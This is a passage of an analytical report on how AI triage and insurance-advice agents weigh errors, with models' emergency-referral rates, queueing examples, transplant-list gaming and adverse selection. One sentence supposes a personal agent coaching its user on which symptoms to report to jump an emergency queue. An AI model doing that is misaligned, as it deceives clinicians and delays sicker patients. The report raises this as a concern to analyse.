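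### Poor diagnosis or the wrong priorities?

A tool can miss an emergency because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger but sets too high a threshold for referral. Yamin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving the same cases to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to the emergency department.

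Comparing the two answers shows the cost ratio a model is using. If it refers every patient it gives more than a 20% chance of an emergency, and nobody below that, it is acting as though k were 4. Real answers don't follow such an exact cutoff, so the researchers used a standard statistical model of choice to find the ratio that best explained each model's decisions.

Their main analysis covered 576 cases, the same 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which physicians thought the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure it had to be in an emergency department. A larger set of 1,248 cases included those 384, counted them as emergencies, and added 288 textbook cases, for a total of 640 emergencies and 608 non-emergencies.

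On the smaller set, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies and sent in about 10% of the people who didn't need to go. The other models in the main comparison, given no instructions about priorities, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. According to Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught 42% of emergencies on the larger set, with a false-alarm rate of 8%.

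All the models, including GPT-5-mini, were good at telling which patients were in more danger. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency from the smaller set, they would assign the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time. On the larger set, the models in the main comparison would do so 88% to 94% of the time. Yamin and colleagues conclude that most of the difference in performance came from the models' priorities rather than their diagnostic ability.

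The default cost ratios favoured safety moderately to strongly, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. A clinic that switched to a cheaper reasoning setting could therefore change its referral policy without anyone deciding to.

When the prompt included the instruction that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies on the smaller set without making more unnecessary referrals. On the larger set, it caught roughly 30% more emergencies and made slightly more unnecessary referrals. If the model had only become more willing to refer people, unnecessary referrals should have risen noticeably on both sets. Stating how bad each error was may also have made its decisions more consistent with its own probability estimates.

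The researchers tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and not every model followed them closely. GPT-5.4 kept close to the requested ratio even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's models did so when they could reason first. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Among patients given a 20% chance of an emergency, for example, the share who had one could be quite different. A hospital therefore can't simply apply the formula's 9.1% threshold to a model's stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians choose a ratio and then use a sample of local cases to find the threshold that achieves it for their model.

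The paper acknowledges that, at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, so no single cost ratio fully explains its failures. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the product, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't published its system prompt or safeguards. The answer options differed too. ChatGPT Health could recommend a doctor within 24–48 hours, but the other models had to answer yes or no about the emergency department, and that alone may have led them to refer more people. The 64 emergencies come from only two conditions. The evidence that prompts can change a model's priorities is much stronger than the explanation of why this product failed.

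Other tests suggest that triage tools differ in skill as well as in priorities. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how they weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. But *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested newer models on breathing problems, found no such pattern. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. It also exaggerated urgency slightly less often than either.

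*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compares two triage tools on 10,030 cases. Among the 4,872 cases at the second most urgent of five levels, the first tool underrated the urgency of 10% and the second underrated 40%. The first tool exaggerated urgency more often at the third level (66% versus 49%), but less often at the second. A better tool can protect some patients without making others wait, which extra caution alone can't do.

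### A thousand callers

As an illustration, suppose 1,000 people seek triage advice in one day, and 100 of them have an emergency. Compare two agents that could advise them. The first catches emergencies and raises false alarms at the rates measured for ChatGPT Health. The second catches every emergency but has a false-alarm rate of 28%. The second agent's two rates are the highest in the ranges for the other models, though no single model necessarily had both.

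| | 48% caught, 10% false alarms | 100% caught, 28% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred | 48 | 100 |
| Emergencies missed | 52 | 0 |
| Unnecessary referrals | 90 | 252 |
| Total referrals | 138 | 352 |

The more cautious agent finds 52 more emergencies and makes 162 more unnecessary referrals, or about 3.1 for each extra emergency. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks missing an emergency is more than 3.1 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, which surely includes almost everyone.

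The result depends heavily on how common emergencies are among the callers. If only 10 of the 1,000 had one, the cautious agent would find about five more emergencies and make 178 more unnecessary referrals. At 34 unnecessary referrals for each extra emergency found, the choice would be much harder. The example's 10% rate is close to the 11% in the 576 test cases, but emergencies are probably far rarer among people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat at midnight.

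Suppose that all these referrals go to a department that can treat 600 patients a day, or 25 an hour, and that another 200 patients arrive without consulting an agent. In the simplest queueing model, patients arrive at random and one team treats them in order. If λ patients arrive per hour and the team can treat μ per hour, the average wait in hours is λ/(μ(μ − λ)). With the first agent, 338 patients arrive in a day and wait about 3 minutes on average. With the second, 552 arrive and wait about 28 minutes. A 63% increase in patients makes the wait nine times as long because a nearly full department has little spare capacity to recover from a busy spell. If the department could treat only 550 patients a day, the queue would keep growing.

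A real department has many clinicians and sees the sickest people first, so these waits aren't realistic, but the example shows who is delayed. The 200 patients who never used an agent wait 25 minutes longer on average, as do the 48 emergency patients the first agent would have referred anyway. Finding 52 more emergencies is probably still worth that delay. Extra referrals are wasteful when they don't find more emergencies. An agent that caught all 100 emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 12% would make 108 unnecessary referrals, and raising that rate to 28% would add 144 more.

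### Do unnecessary visits delay sicker patients?

Researchers disagree about how much a patient with a minor problem delays others. *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times* (2007) used records of every emergency visit in Ontario from April 2002 to March 2003. For every ten patients with minor problems who arrived in an eight-hour period, sicker patients waited 2.1 minutes longer to see a physician and stayed 5.4 minutes longer in total. At that rate, the 162 extra unnecessary referrals in the example, if spread evenly over the day, would make sicker patients wait about 11 minutes longer to see a physician.

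Later research disputes the conclusion that such effects are negligible, because the Ontario method misses how a delay spreads through a queue. That research used the waiting times that hospitals show to less urgent patients, and found that each additional less urgent patient substantially delayed the start of treatment for urgent patients, who waited longer to reach triage and whose lab tests took longer. If this is right, a chatbot that causes many needless visits does more harm than the older estimate implies, particularly in an already crowded department.

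Longer stays in emergency departments are associated with more deaths. *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), from Britain's Office for National Statistics, used the records of 6.7 million people. The odds of dying within 30 days of leaving the department were 1.6 times as high for patients who spent six hours there, and 2.1 times as high for those who spent twelve, as for those who spent two. The analysis adjusted for factors including age, existing illnesses and the reason for the visit. But it had no data on overcrowding, and some people stay longer because they need specialist care, so it can't establish that the waiting caused the deaths.

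An earlier analysis of patients admitted from English emergency departments similarly found about one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward took longer than six to eight hours. These delays usually happen because the wards have no free beds. A person with heartburn goes home without taking a ward bed, so this death rate shouldn't be used to estimate deaths from a chatbot's needless referrals. Those referrals would mainly slow the earlier stages, when staff assess patients and start treatment.

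Crowding may do the most harm to patients in the middle, who are ill but not ill enough to be seen first. *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients*, a Finnish study by Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues (2023), found that these patients were more likely to die within 10 days when the department was crowded. *Emergency department crowding during a 360-day period* found no significant link between crowding and death within 24 hours, and suggests that triage may have protected the sickest. It had no data on how ill each patient was, and would have missed any later deaths.

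### Is AI sending more people to hospital?

So far there are more anecdotes than measurements. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* (2026) collects clinicians' complaints. One is about a patient with a cat bite whose chatbot recommended urgent care, which may have been good advice, since cat bites often become infected. *Emerging shadow health systems* warns that chatbots could add to the pressure on emergency departments by making mild symptoms sound serious, and could cause delays and costlier treatment later by missing serious ones.

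Surveys suggest that AI tools lead some people to seek care and others to delay or skip it. In Saudi Arabia, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that 25% of participants had sought medical care because an AI tool recommended it, while 22% had postponed seeing a doctor because one reassured them. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that about 14 million US adults have skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using AI. *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* found that 12% of 2,460 people surveyed had put off or cancelled care on AI advice. These figures don't show how many of the visits made or missed were necessary, so even the overall effect on emergency departments is unknown.

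The best evidence that a chatbot's caution changes what happens in a clinic comes from a randomised trial of more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues gave some patients access to a chatbot before an appointment. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of being sued, since a developer risks little when its chatbot recommends a test and someone else pays for it.

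Patients with access to the chatbot were 2.7 percentage points more likely to have a test, from a base of 23%, and 4.6 points less likely to get a prescription, from a base of 87%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effect on testing among users was much larger, at 16 points. Total spending didn't change. The patients already had appointments, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make more people seek care. It also doesn't show whether the additional tests were useful or kept anyone else waiting. But it does show that a developer's default attitude to risk can influence a doctor's decisions through a patient who never chose it.

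### Doctors and the transplant list

Doctors have long faced a similar conflict over donated organs. Organs are scarce, so when a doctor moves one patient up the list, others move down.

Until 2002, American patients waiting for a liver could get higher priority by being in intensive care, and their own doctors helped decide who went there. In 2003 the University of Illinois paid $2 million to settle claims that its hospital had used intensive care to move patients up the list. By then a new system based priority mainly on blood tests and no longer counted intensive care. The economist Jason Snyder found that after the change, the use of intensive care fell most in areas with several competing transplant centres. Medical need alone can't easily explain that pattern, because competition between hospitals doesn't make patients sicker.

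Heart patients are a more ambiguous case. In October 2018 the United States replaced its three priority tiers for adults with six, and patients with a balloon pump in the aorta generally qualified for the second-highest. The share of transplant recipients who had been on such a pump soon rose from under a tenth to about a quarter. Doctors can also request an exception if they think the standard criteria understate the danger to their patient, and review boards approve most requests. Some of these patients surely needed the pump or the exception. But a balloon pump can cause bleeding and infection, and a doctor who avoids it when others don't may leave a patient waiting behind people who are no sicker. Once enough doctors use the pump to gain priority, it stops giving anyone an advantage, and all their patients bear its risks.

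The obvious reply is that a patient's advocate owes loyalty to the patient. A sick person who suspects their doctor or chatbot is quietly saving resources for somebody else has good reason to exaggerate symptoms or go elsewhere. Missed emergencies also kill people, and they are easy to overlook because someone who stays at home never appears in hospital waiting times. If ChatGPT Health had kept people away to shorten the queue, its failures with asthma would have been worse.

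For emergency advice this reply is mostly right, as long as the agent's estimate of the danger is honest. A nurse, not the agent, decides who gets treated first. The nurse can measure an asthma patient's oxygen level, whatever the agent said, and move that patient ahead of someone with a sore throat. Transplant lists had a weaker check, because the doctor's choice of treatment was part of the evidence for how sick the patient was. A personal agent would create the same problem in an emergency department if it coached its user on which symptoms to report in order to be seen sooner.

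## Why can an insurance pool shrink when every buyer chooses well?

When an insurer charges everyone in a pool the average expected claim, low-risk people pay more than their own expected claims and high-risk people pay less. This can still suit everyone if the low-risk people are cautious enough, but they have the least reason to stay.

Economists call it adverse selection when buyers with higher expected claims take more cover, which raises its price for everyone in the pool. George Akerlof described the problem in a 1970 paper on used cars, whose sellers know more about them than buyers do. He thought it also explained why people over 65 had such trouble buying health insurance.

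### Five buyers and one price

Suppose Amy, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve have expected claims of $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 a year. Each has a risk margin of $800, so Amy would pay up to $1,800 for cover and Eve up to $5,800. The insurer knows the average but not each person's expected claims, so it starts by charging everyone $3,000.

Amy and Ben leave because the cover is worth only $1,800 and $2,800 to them. The remaining three buyers' claims average $4,000, so the insurer raises the price to $4,000. Cleo was willing to pay $3,000 but won't pay more than $3,800, so she leaves too. Dan and Eve's claims average $4,500, and both will pay that much, so the price settles there.

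Although nobody made a mistake, Amy, Ben and Cleo have each lost cover that they valued at $800 more than it cost to provide, a total loss of $2,400.

If all five had renewed out of habit without looking at the price, the pool would not have shrunk and the average claim would have stayed at $3,000. The table compares each person's gain, which is the most they would pay for cover minus the price they pay.

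| | Expected claims | Would pay up to | Gain if all renew at $3,000 | Gain if all choose for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | $1,000 | $1,800 | −$1,200 | $0 |
| Ben | $2,000 | $2,800 | −$200 | $0 |
| Cleo | $3,000 | $3,800 | $800 | $0 |
| Dan | $4,000 | $4,800 | $1,800 | $300 |
| Eve | $5,000 | $5,800 | $2,800 | $1,300 |
| Total | | | $4,000 | $1,600 |

By choosing well, Amy and Ben gain $1,400 between them, and the other three lose $3,800. Staying in a plan out of habit, which economists call inertia, is hardly a fair way to pay for a pool, since it costs Amy $1,200 a year. But Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, estimated that reducing inertia at one large firm would make adverse selection substantially worse.

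Part of what the others lose is a transfer to the buyer who leaves. Suppose Amy's agent tells her to leave, while the other four renew out of habit. The price rises to $3,500, and the four pay $2,000 more in total, which is exactly how much Amy's premium used to exceed her expected claims. Amy is better off by $1,200. The other $800 is her risk margin, which nobody gets.

### Comparing the price with the cost of one more person

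Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2010), in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, describe the problem with three curves. The demand curve ranks people by how much they would pay. The marginal cost curve gives the expected claims of the person who is only just willing to buy at each price, and the average cost curve gives the average for everyone who buys. In the five-person pool, the curves look like this as the price falls and people join:

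| People with cover | Last to join | Would pay up to | Own expected claims (marginal cost) | Average claims of all who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eve | $5,800 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | Dan | $4,800 | $4,000 | $4,500 |
| 3 | Cleo | $3,800 | $3,000 | $4,000 |
| 4 | Ben | $2,800 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| 5 | Amy | $1,800 | $1,000 | $3,000 |

All five people are worth insuring because each would pay more than their own expected claims. But the insurer has to charge the average expected claims of everyone it covers, so it loses anyone who would pay less than that. This leaves only Dan and Eve in the pool, at a price of $4,500. An insurer could also break even by charging $5,000 and covering only Eve, but a competitor could then charge $4,600, win both Dan and Eve, and make a profit. Einav and colleagues therefore take the lowest break-even price as the outcome.

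Researchers can work out marginal cost from the average claims in insurers' records. If two buyers average $4,500 in claims and adding a third lowers the average to $4,000, total claims rise from $9,000 to $12,000, so the third buyer costs $3,000. With real data, this requires prices that vary for reasons unrelated to buyers' health. If the people who buy at a higher price have higher average claims, the selection is adverse.

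This method also avoids a weakness in the older test, which checked whether people with more insurance made more claims. They might claim more because they were sicker to begin with, or because of moral hazard, where people take less care or use more services when someone else pays. Einav and colleagues compare people who all hold the same policy, so differences in cover can't explain differences in claims. Among employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, they found adverse selection but estimated that it cost less than $10 per employee a year.

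Adverse selection can be this mild when people value protection highly or differ little in their risks. If the five buyers' expected claims are unchanged and they all have the same risk margin, everyone stays when that margin is at least $2,000. Four stay when it is at least $1,500, three when it is at least $1,000, and two when it is at least $500. Below $500, only Eve has insurance.

Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, show that a pool can disappear if the riskiest people are certain to have a loss, because nobody pays extra for protection against a certainty. The decline may take years if insurers base each year's price on the previous year's claims, as many health insurers do. Economists call this decline a death spiral, and one health plan for Harvard employees went through it.

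### What if insurers can also change the cover?

In the five-person example, the policy stays the same and only its price changes. In 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed a market in which insurers also choose how much cover to offer. Low-risk people can then buy a policy with less cover, which high-risk people don't want, instead of having to choose between an expensive policy and none.

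An earlier example in this report described a person with $10,000, square-root utility and a 10% chance of an $8,400 bill. Suppose someone else is identical except that their chance of the bill is 30%. Full cover priced at their expected claims costs the high-risk person $2,520, leaving them with $7,480 and a utility of about 86.5. The same cover for the low-risk person should cost $840, but an insurer that offered it at that price would also attract the high-risk person and lose money.

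The insurer can instead offer to pay $1,800 of the bill for a premium of $180. The high-risk person's expected utility from this policy would be

0.7 × √9,820 + 0.3 × √3,220 ≈ 86.4

For the high-risk person, that is slightly worse than full cover for $2,520, so they choose full cover. The low-risk person buys the thin policy and is about $163 better off than with no insurance, but full cover at $840 would have left them $324 better off. The low-risk person bears the whole loss, because the high-risk person gets the same policy at the same price as they would if the insurer could see everyone's risk.

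If fewer than about one in ten customers had the higher risk, both groups would prefer to share a full policy at the average price. That arrangement wouldn't last either, because a competitor could offer slightly less cover for slightly less money and attract only the low-risk customers. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that such a market may have no stable outcome.

The 30-year-old in the report's opening example chose a high deductible, which is one kind of thin policy. A person might choose a thin policy because they are healthy or because they don't mind risk, and which reason it is matters to everyone else in the pool.

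### How caution can hold a pool together

So far, all five buyers have been equally cautious. Now suppose that Amy has a risk margin of $2,200 and Ben has one of $1,500, while Cleo, Dan and Eve still have margins of $800 and everyone's expected claims stay the same. Amy would now pay up to $3,200 and Ben up to $3,500, so all five buy at $3,000. In total, the cover is worth $6,100 more to them than they pay for it. Amy still pays three times her expected claims, but she would now stay in the pool even if she weren't buying out of habit.

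The pool would also break even at $3,500 without Amy, at $4,500 with only Dan and Eve, or at $5,000 with only Eve. Competition should bring the price down to $3,000, because an insurer that charged $3,100 would attract all five and make a profit. But insurers that charged last year's average cost could stay at $4,500. If a year of bad advice drove Amy, Ben and Cleo away, better advice the next year wouldn't necessarily bring them back.

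In this example, the buyers who cost more to insure still value cover more, so the selection is adverse, though harmless. Selection is advantageous when cautious people with low expected claims value cover so much that they buy more of it than riskier people do. New customers then raise the average claim instead of lowering it, and a market can end up with too much insurance.

For instance, suppose an insurer spends $1,000 running each policy. A cautious driver has expected claims of $1,000 and would pay $4,000 for cover. A bold driver has expected claims of $2,400 and would pay $2,900. Insuring the bold driver costs $3,400, which is $500 more than the cover is worth to them. But if the insurer charges both drivers the average cost of $2,700, the bold driver buys a policy. The cautious driver then pays $700 more than their own policy costs, and $500 of that is wasted.

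### Do cautious people cost insurers less?

Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, looked for this pattern in long-term care insurance, which helps pay for nursing homes and care at home. They used a survey that followed about 5,000 older Americans from 1995 to 2000. At the start, when their average age was 78, the survey asked how likely they were to move to a nursing home within five years. The average answer was 18%, and 16% moved to one in that time.

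Finkelstein and McGarry found that people knew something about their own risk of entering a nursing home that insurers didn't. Among people whom the industry's model rated as equally risky, those who put their chance of entering a nursing home 10 percentage points higher were 0.4 points more likely to enter one and 1 point more likely to have insurance. That looks like adverse selection, although moral hazard could explain some of it. Yet people with insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than people without it. Among wealthy people with no condition that would make an insurer turn them down, those with insurance were about 3 points less likely to enter one.

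Caution seems to be part of the explanation. People who always wore a seat belt were about 5 percentage points more likely to have insurance, a large difference given that only 11% of the whole group had it. They were also about 3 points less likely to enter a nursing home. People who used more preventive care, such as flu shots and cancer screening, were also more likely to have insurance and less likely to enter a nursing home. The same was true of wealthier people, but that probably has less to do with caution. Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, pays for care once someone has used up almost all their savings, so people with few savings have less need for private insurance.

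The evidence on caution is only suggestive. When Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything that insurers ask about health, the links between cautious habits and nursing home entry became too weak to distinguish from chance. They also point out that cautious behaviour isn't quite the same as risk aversion, since a flu shot makes illness less likely as well as narrowing the range of outcomes. People who used more preventive care tended to overestimate their chance of entering a nursing home. Some may have bought insurance for that reason, and an agent with a better forecast would have talked them out of it.

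Fang, Keane and Silverman (2008), in *Sources of Advantageous Selection*, found a different explanation in the market for Medigap, private insurance for costs that Medicare doesn't cover. Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people. *Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard and the Demand for Medigap Insurance* explains that insurers may base Medigap prices only on age, gender, state and smoking, so they can't charge people more for being sick.

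After allowing for price, people with Medigap spent $4,000 less on medical care than people without it. But among people in similar health, those with Medigap spent $2,000 more. Both figures can be right only if healthier people are more likely to buy Medigap, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

Fang and colleagues traced this to income, education, how long people expected to live, how far ahead they planned their finances, and cognitive ability. Surprisingly, attitudes to risk didn't seem to contribute. Cognitive ability was especially important, which fits the view that many older people struggle to understand the rules of Medicare and Medigap. Among people who were alike in these respects, those with higher expected medical costs were more likely to buy.

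If that is right, confusion was keeping some sicker people out of Medigap. An agent that explained the rules would help them, but their claims would raise premiums for existing members.

Caution might even make adverse selection worse in some markets. Finkelstein and McGarry cite research on car insurance by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in which more risk-averse drivers also tended to have higher risks, so a cautious customer doesn't necessarily cost less to insure.

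### Better forecasts and better-measured caution

An agent can improve a person's choice of insurance by correcting their estimate of what they will claim, or by measuring more accurately how much they value protection. These improvements can have opposite effects on the size of an insurance pool.

Suppose Amy has a risk margin of $800 but wrongly expects to claim $2,500. She would pay up to $3,300, so she stays in the pool at $3,000. An agent that correctly forecasts claims of $1,000 advises her to leave, and if Ben leaves too, Cleo soon follows. Now suppose Amy's margin is $2,200, but a comparison website assumes that everyone's is $800 and tells her to leave. An agent that measures her margin correctly also gives her better advice than she had before, but this time the advice is to stay, and the pool survives.

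Measuring buyers' caution more exactly doesn't always help the pool. If Amy turned out to be bolder than the website assumed, the agent would have even more reason to tell her to leave. Better measurement keeps the pool from shrinking only if the people with low expected claims tend to be the cautious ones.

Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2018), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, work out when better choices help a market as a whole. They split what a person would pay for insurance, w, into three parts:

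w = s + c + f

Here c is the person's expected cost to the insurer. The surplus, s, is how much more the cover is really worth to them than that cost. In the five-person pool, the surplus is the risk margin. The friction, f, is how much mistakes and poor information raise or lower what the person would pay. Amy's wrong forecast gave her a friction of $1,500.

If a tool removes a share α of everyone's friction, each person's willingness to pay becomes w − αf. This changes total demand for cover, like a tax if the people on the verge of buying had overvalued it and like a subsidy if they had undervalued it. It also changes who buys, as people who truly value the cover more replace people who had overestimated its value. That is good if the new buyers have a higher surplus, but it raises the price if they mainly have higher costs.

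Handel and colleagues put these effects into two formulas. The first gives the change in Q, the share of people who buy, and the second gives the change in W, the total surplus:

Q′(α) = −η × [E(f) − h × cov(c, f)]

W′(α) = E(s) × Q′(α) − g × cov(s, f)

E and cov are the average and covariance among people who are only just willing to buy. η is how much a one-dollar subsidy would raise the share of people with cover, h is the fraction of buyers who would leave if the price rose by a dollar, and g measures how many people are close to the decision. If two people would pay the same amount, the one with the larger friction has a lower true value. That person's surplus, cost or both must be lower, so the covariances are usually negative. When cov(c, f) is strongly negative, correcting mistakes brings in people who cost more to insure, which reduces coverage. Correcting mistakes raises total surplus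 when cov(s, f) is strongly negative, because it brings in people who value protection more.

So in a competitive market with too little insurance, correcting mistakes does less good, and may do harm, under three conditions:

- people on the verge of buying overestimate what cover is worth;
- correcting them sorts people strongly by cost;
- it sorts them only weakly by how much they value protection.

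Handel and colleagues tested this with simulations of 10,000 consumers who could add full cover to a basic plan with a $3,000 deductible. In the cases below, people's mistakes averaged zero but had a standard deviation of $2,000. The last column compares the total surplus with the surplus if everyone had full cover.

| Differences in expected cost | Average risk aversion | Share with full cover, before and after removing mistakes | Share of possible surplus, before and after |
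|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Low | 51% → 11% | 61% → 23% |
| Large | High | 64% → 91% | 67% → 95% |
| Smaller | Low | 56% → 39% | 61% → 55% |

The first two markets differ only in how risk-averse people are on average, but removing the same mistakes nearly destroys one and greatly improves the other. When people value protection highly, most of them buy, so those who hesitate are mostly people who underestimate the cover, and correcting their mistake leads them to buy. When people value protection less, removing mistakes makes the cost of insuring each person play a much larger part in who buys.

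Coverage can fall while surplus rises. In the market with smaller cost differences, reducing the standard deviation of mistakes from $2,000 to $500 lowered coverage from 56% to 53% but raised the share of possible surplus achieved from 61% to 66%, because a larger share of the people with cover valued it.

These simulations assume perfect competition and no moral hazard, and the government provides the basic plan. Pools are more fragile if insurers also compete to sell the basic plan. Healthy people who move to it then lower its price and raise the price of the generous plan, so the gap between the two widens faster. In that case, better choices are beneficial overall only if people differ more in how much they value protection. Risk adjustment, which pays insurers more for enrolling people with higher expected costs, can make better choices beneficial where they would otherwise do harm overall.

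A pool is most likely to break up when agents forecast claims accurately but take little account of their users' caution. Most of the models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk-neutral by default. If agents with that default chose for all five buyers, each buyer would pay no more than their own expected claims, and Eve would be the only one still insured, at $5,000.

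## What happened when people were helped to choose better insurance?

Helping people choose insurance usually improves their own choices. Economists disagree more about how it affects everyone else, because that depends on how premiums change when thousands of people switch plans. The main evidence comes from one large employer, a Medicare exchange whose brokers used an AI tool, and California's insurance exchange.

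### An employer where better choices did harm

Handel studied a large firm that changed its health plans and required every employee to choose one that year. In later years, anyone who did nothing stayed in the same plan, even if its price had changed a lot. Handel estimated how strongly inertia affected employees by comparing the choices they made in the first year with those they made later. The average employee acted as if switching plans cost about $2,032 a year, so they would switch only if another plan was better by roughly that much.

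Handel then simulated a policy that reduced inertia. With premiums held fixed, employees were better off because more of them ended up in plans that suited them. But when premiums adjusted to each plan's claims, healthier employees left the generous plans and the price of those plans rose. Total welfare (the value people get from their cover, minus what it costs to provide) fell, doubling the loss that adverse selection was already causing.

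This study measured inertia from real choices, but it estimated the fall in welfare using a model of a single employer with a short list of plans.

### An AI tool for brokers

Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2021), in *Managing Intelligence*, studied a tool in actual use on a private exchange where retirees from large companies buy Medicare plans. The study covers only plans with prescription drug coverage in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's standard cover. Customers had to enrol through a broker, whom the exchange assigned at random. A broker's bonus didn't depend on which Medicare Advantage plan the customer picked, so the brokers had less reason to steer people than many insurance sellers do.

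The tool came from a company called Picwell. Few brokers used it in 2015. For the 2017 enrolment season, the exchange built it into the brokers' software and required them to run it for every customer. It works in three steps:

1. The broker enters the customer's age, sex, location and prescriptions. A machine-learning model, trained on the claims of about 1.2 million people, finds a group of similar people.
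2. The tool applies each plan's rules to that group's claims, which gives a range of possible out-of-pocket costs under each plan.
3. It converts each range, together with the premium, into a certainty equivalent and scores every plan from 0 to 100 by how close it comes to the best one.

The third step needs a figure for the customer's risk aversion. Picwell normally gets this from survey questions, but it wasn't allowed to ask them here, so the tool assumed the same level for every customer. At that level, a person would pay about $550 to avoid an even chance of a $1,000 bill. The tool tailored its claims forecast to each customer but not its measure of risk aversion, the combination most likely to break up an insurance pool.

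Customers' choices changed a great deal between the two years.

| | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on $1 of premium, compared with $1 of expected out-of-pocket costs | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Average extra cost compared with the cheapest plan for that customer | $1,261 | $895 |
| Customers in the cheapest plan | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| Customers within $500 of the cheapest plan | 24.2% | 47.4% |

In 2015, brokers and customers gave $100 of premium as much weight as $650 of expected medical bills. This was an expensive mistake, because a dollar costs the same whether it goes to the insurer or the hospital. By 2017, they gave a dollar of premium and a dollar of expected bills nearly equal weight.

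The available plans also changed between the two years. To allow for this, Gruber and colleagues estimated what the 2017 customers would have chosen if they had weighed plans as people did in 2015. Those choices would have cost an average of $1,173 more than the cheapest plan. The customers' actual choices cost $895 more, so the improvement was $278 a year.

The $278 comes from comparing one year with another, because every broker got the tool at about the same time. The random assignment kept good brokers from getting easier customers, but it didn't determine who got the tool. Gruber and colleagues found that Medicare Advantage buyers in general were moving towards plans with higher out-of-pocket costs, so a general change in tastes is an unlikely explanation. All four researchers own stakes in Picwell, though, and one of them worked there.

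The $278 also counts only money. A customer might sensibly pay more to keep a particular doctor, and the tool didn't consider doctors. The brokers seem to have partly made up for this. Many customers still chose Kaiser Permanente, an insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics, although its plans tended to score poorly. But among customers who stood to lose more than $1,000 a year by choosing Kaiser, the share who chose it fell from 61% to 25%. Customers who followed the tool's advice also seemed happier. Of those who enrolled in a plan it rated "good" in 2017, 4.0% switched the next year, compared with 7.1% of those in lower-rated plans.

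### Healthy people moved to thinner plans

Gruber and colleagues also checked whether sicker customers chose more generous plans once the tool was in use. In 2015, healthy and sick customers chose plans with similar premiums, but in 2017 customers with higher expected medical spending chose plans with higher premiums. The healthiest tenth of customers changed most. They were more likely than others to choose a high-premium plan in 2015, and much less likely to by 2017. Health also became more closely linked to whether customers chose a plan with no premium, which tends to offer less cover. The link between health and the share of medical costs a plan covers was still fairly weak in 2017.

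Part of the explanation may be that the tool made brokers more alike. In 2015, customers of the worst fifth of brokers lost an average of $1,734 a year compared with their cheapest plan, while customers of the best fifth lost $893. The gap almost disappeared in 2017. When brokers make different mistakes, some healthy people end up in generous plans by accident and help pay for them, but a shared tool prevents many of these mistakes at once.

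Sorting by actual claims may have been weaker than sorting by expected spending. The tool's forecasts accounted for only about 7% of the variation in people's medical spending, excluding drugs, because much of a year's illness is hard to predict from age, sex and prescriptions. Some customers who looked healthy and moved to a less generous plan will have had high claims that year.

This was the first direct evidence that correcting buyers' mistakes increases sorting by health in a real market, but Gruber and colleagues had good reasons not to estimate what it cost anyone. Medicare's risk adjustment softens the effect on premiums. Insurers also set their prices for whole counties, and the exchange's customers were only about 0.2% of the Medicare Advantage members in the comparison data, too few to change those prices. These customers benefited from better advice without the price changes that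 might follow if everyone had it.

### Cheaper premiums in California

California's exchange serves people who can't get affordable insurance from an employer or the government. Its plans come in standard tiers, mainly bronze, silver, gold and platinum, with bronze the least generous of the four. Four insurers dominate the market. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, 2021) used records of nearly ten million plan choices from 2014 to 2018.

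Nearly 80% of people who renewed their insurance stayed in the same plan. New customers paid lower premiums than renewing ones, and insurers with larger market shares raised their premiums more the following year. Inertia can explain both pricing patterns, because an insurer whose customers rarely leave can raise its price without losing many of them. Economists call this ability to charge above the competitive price "market power."

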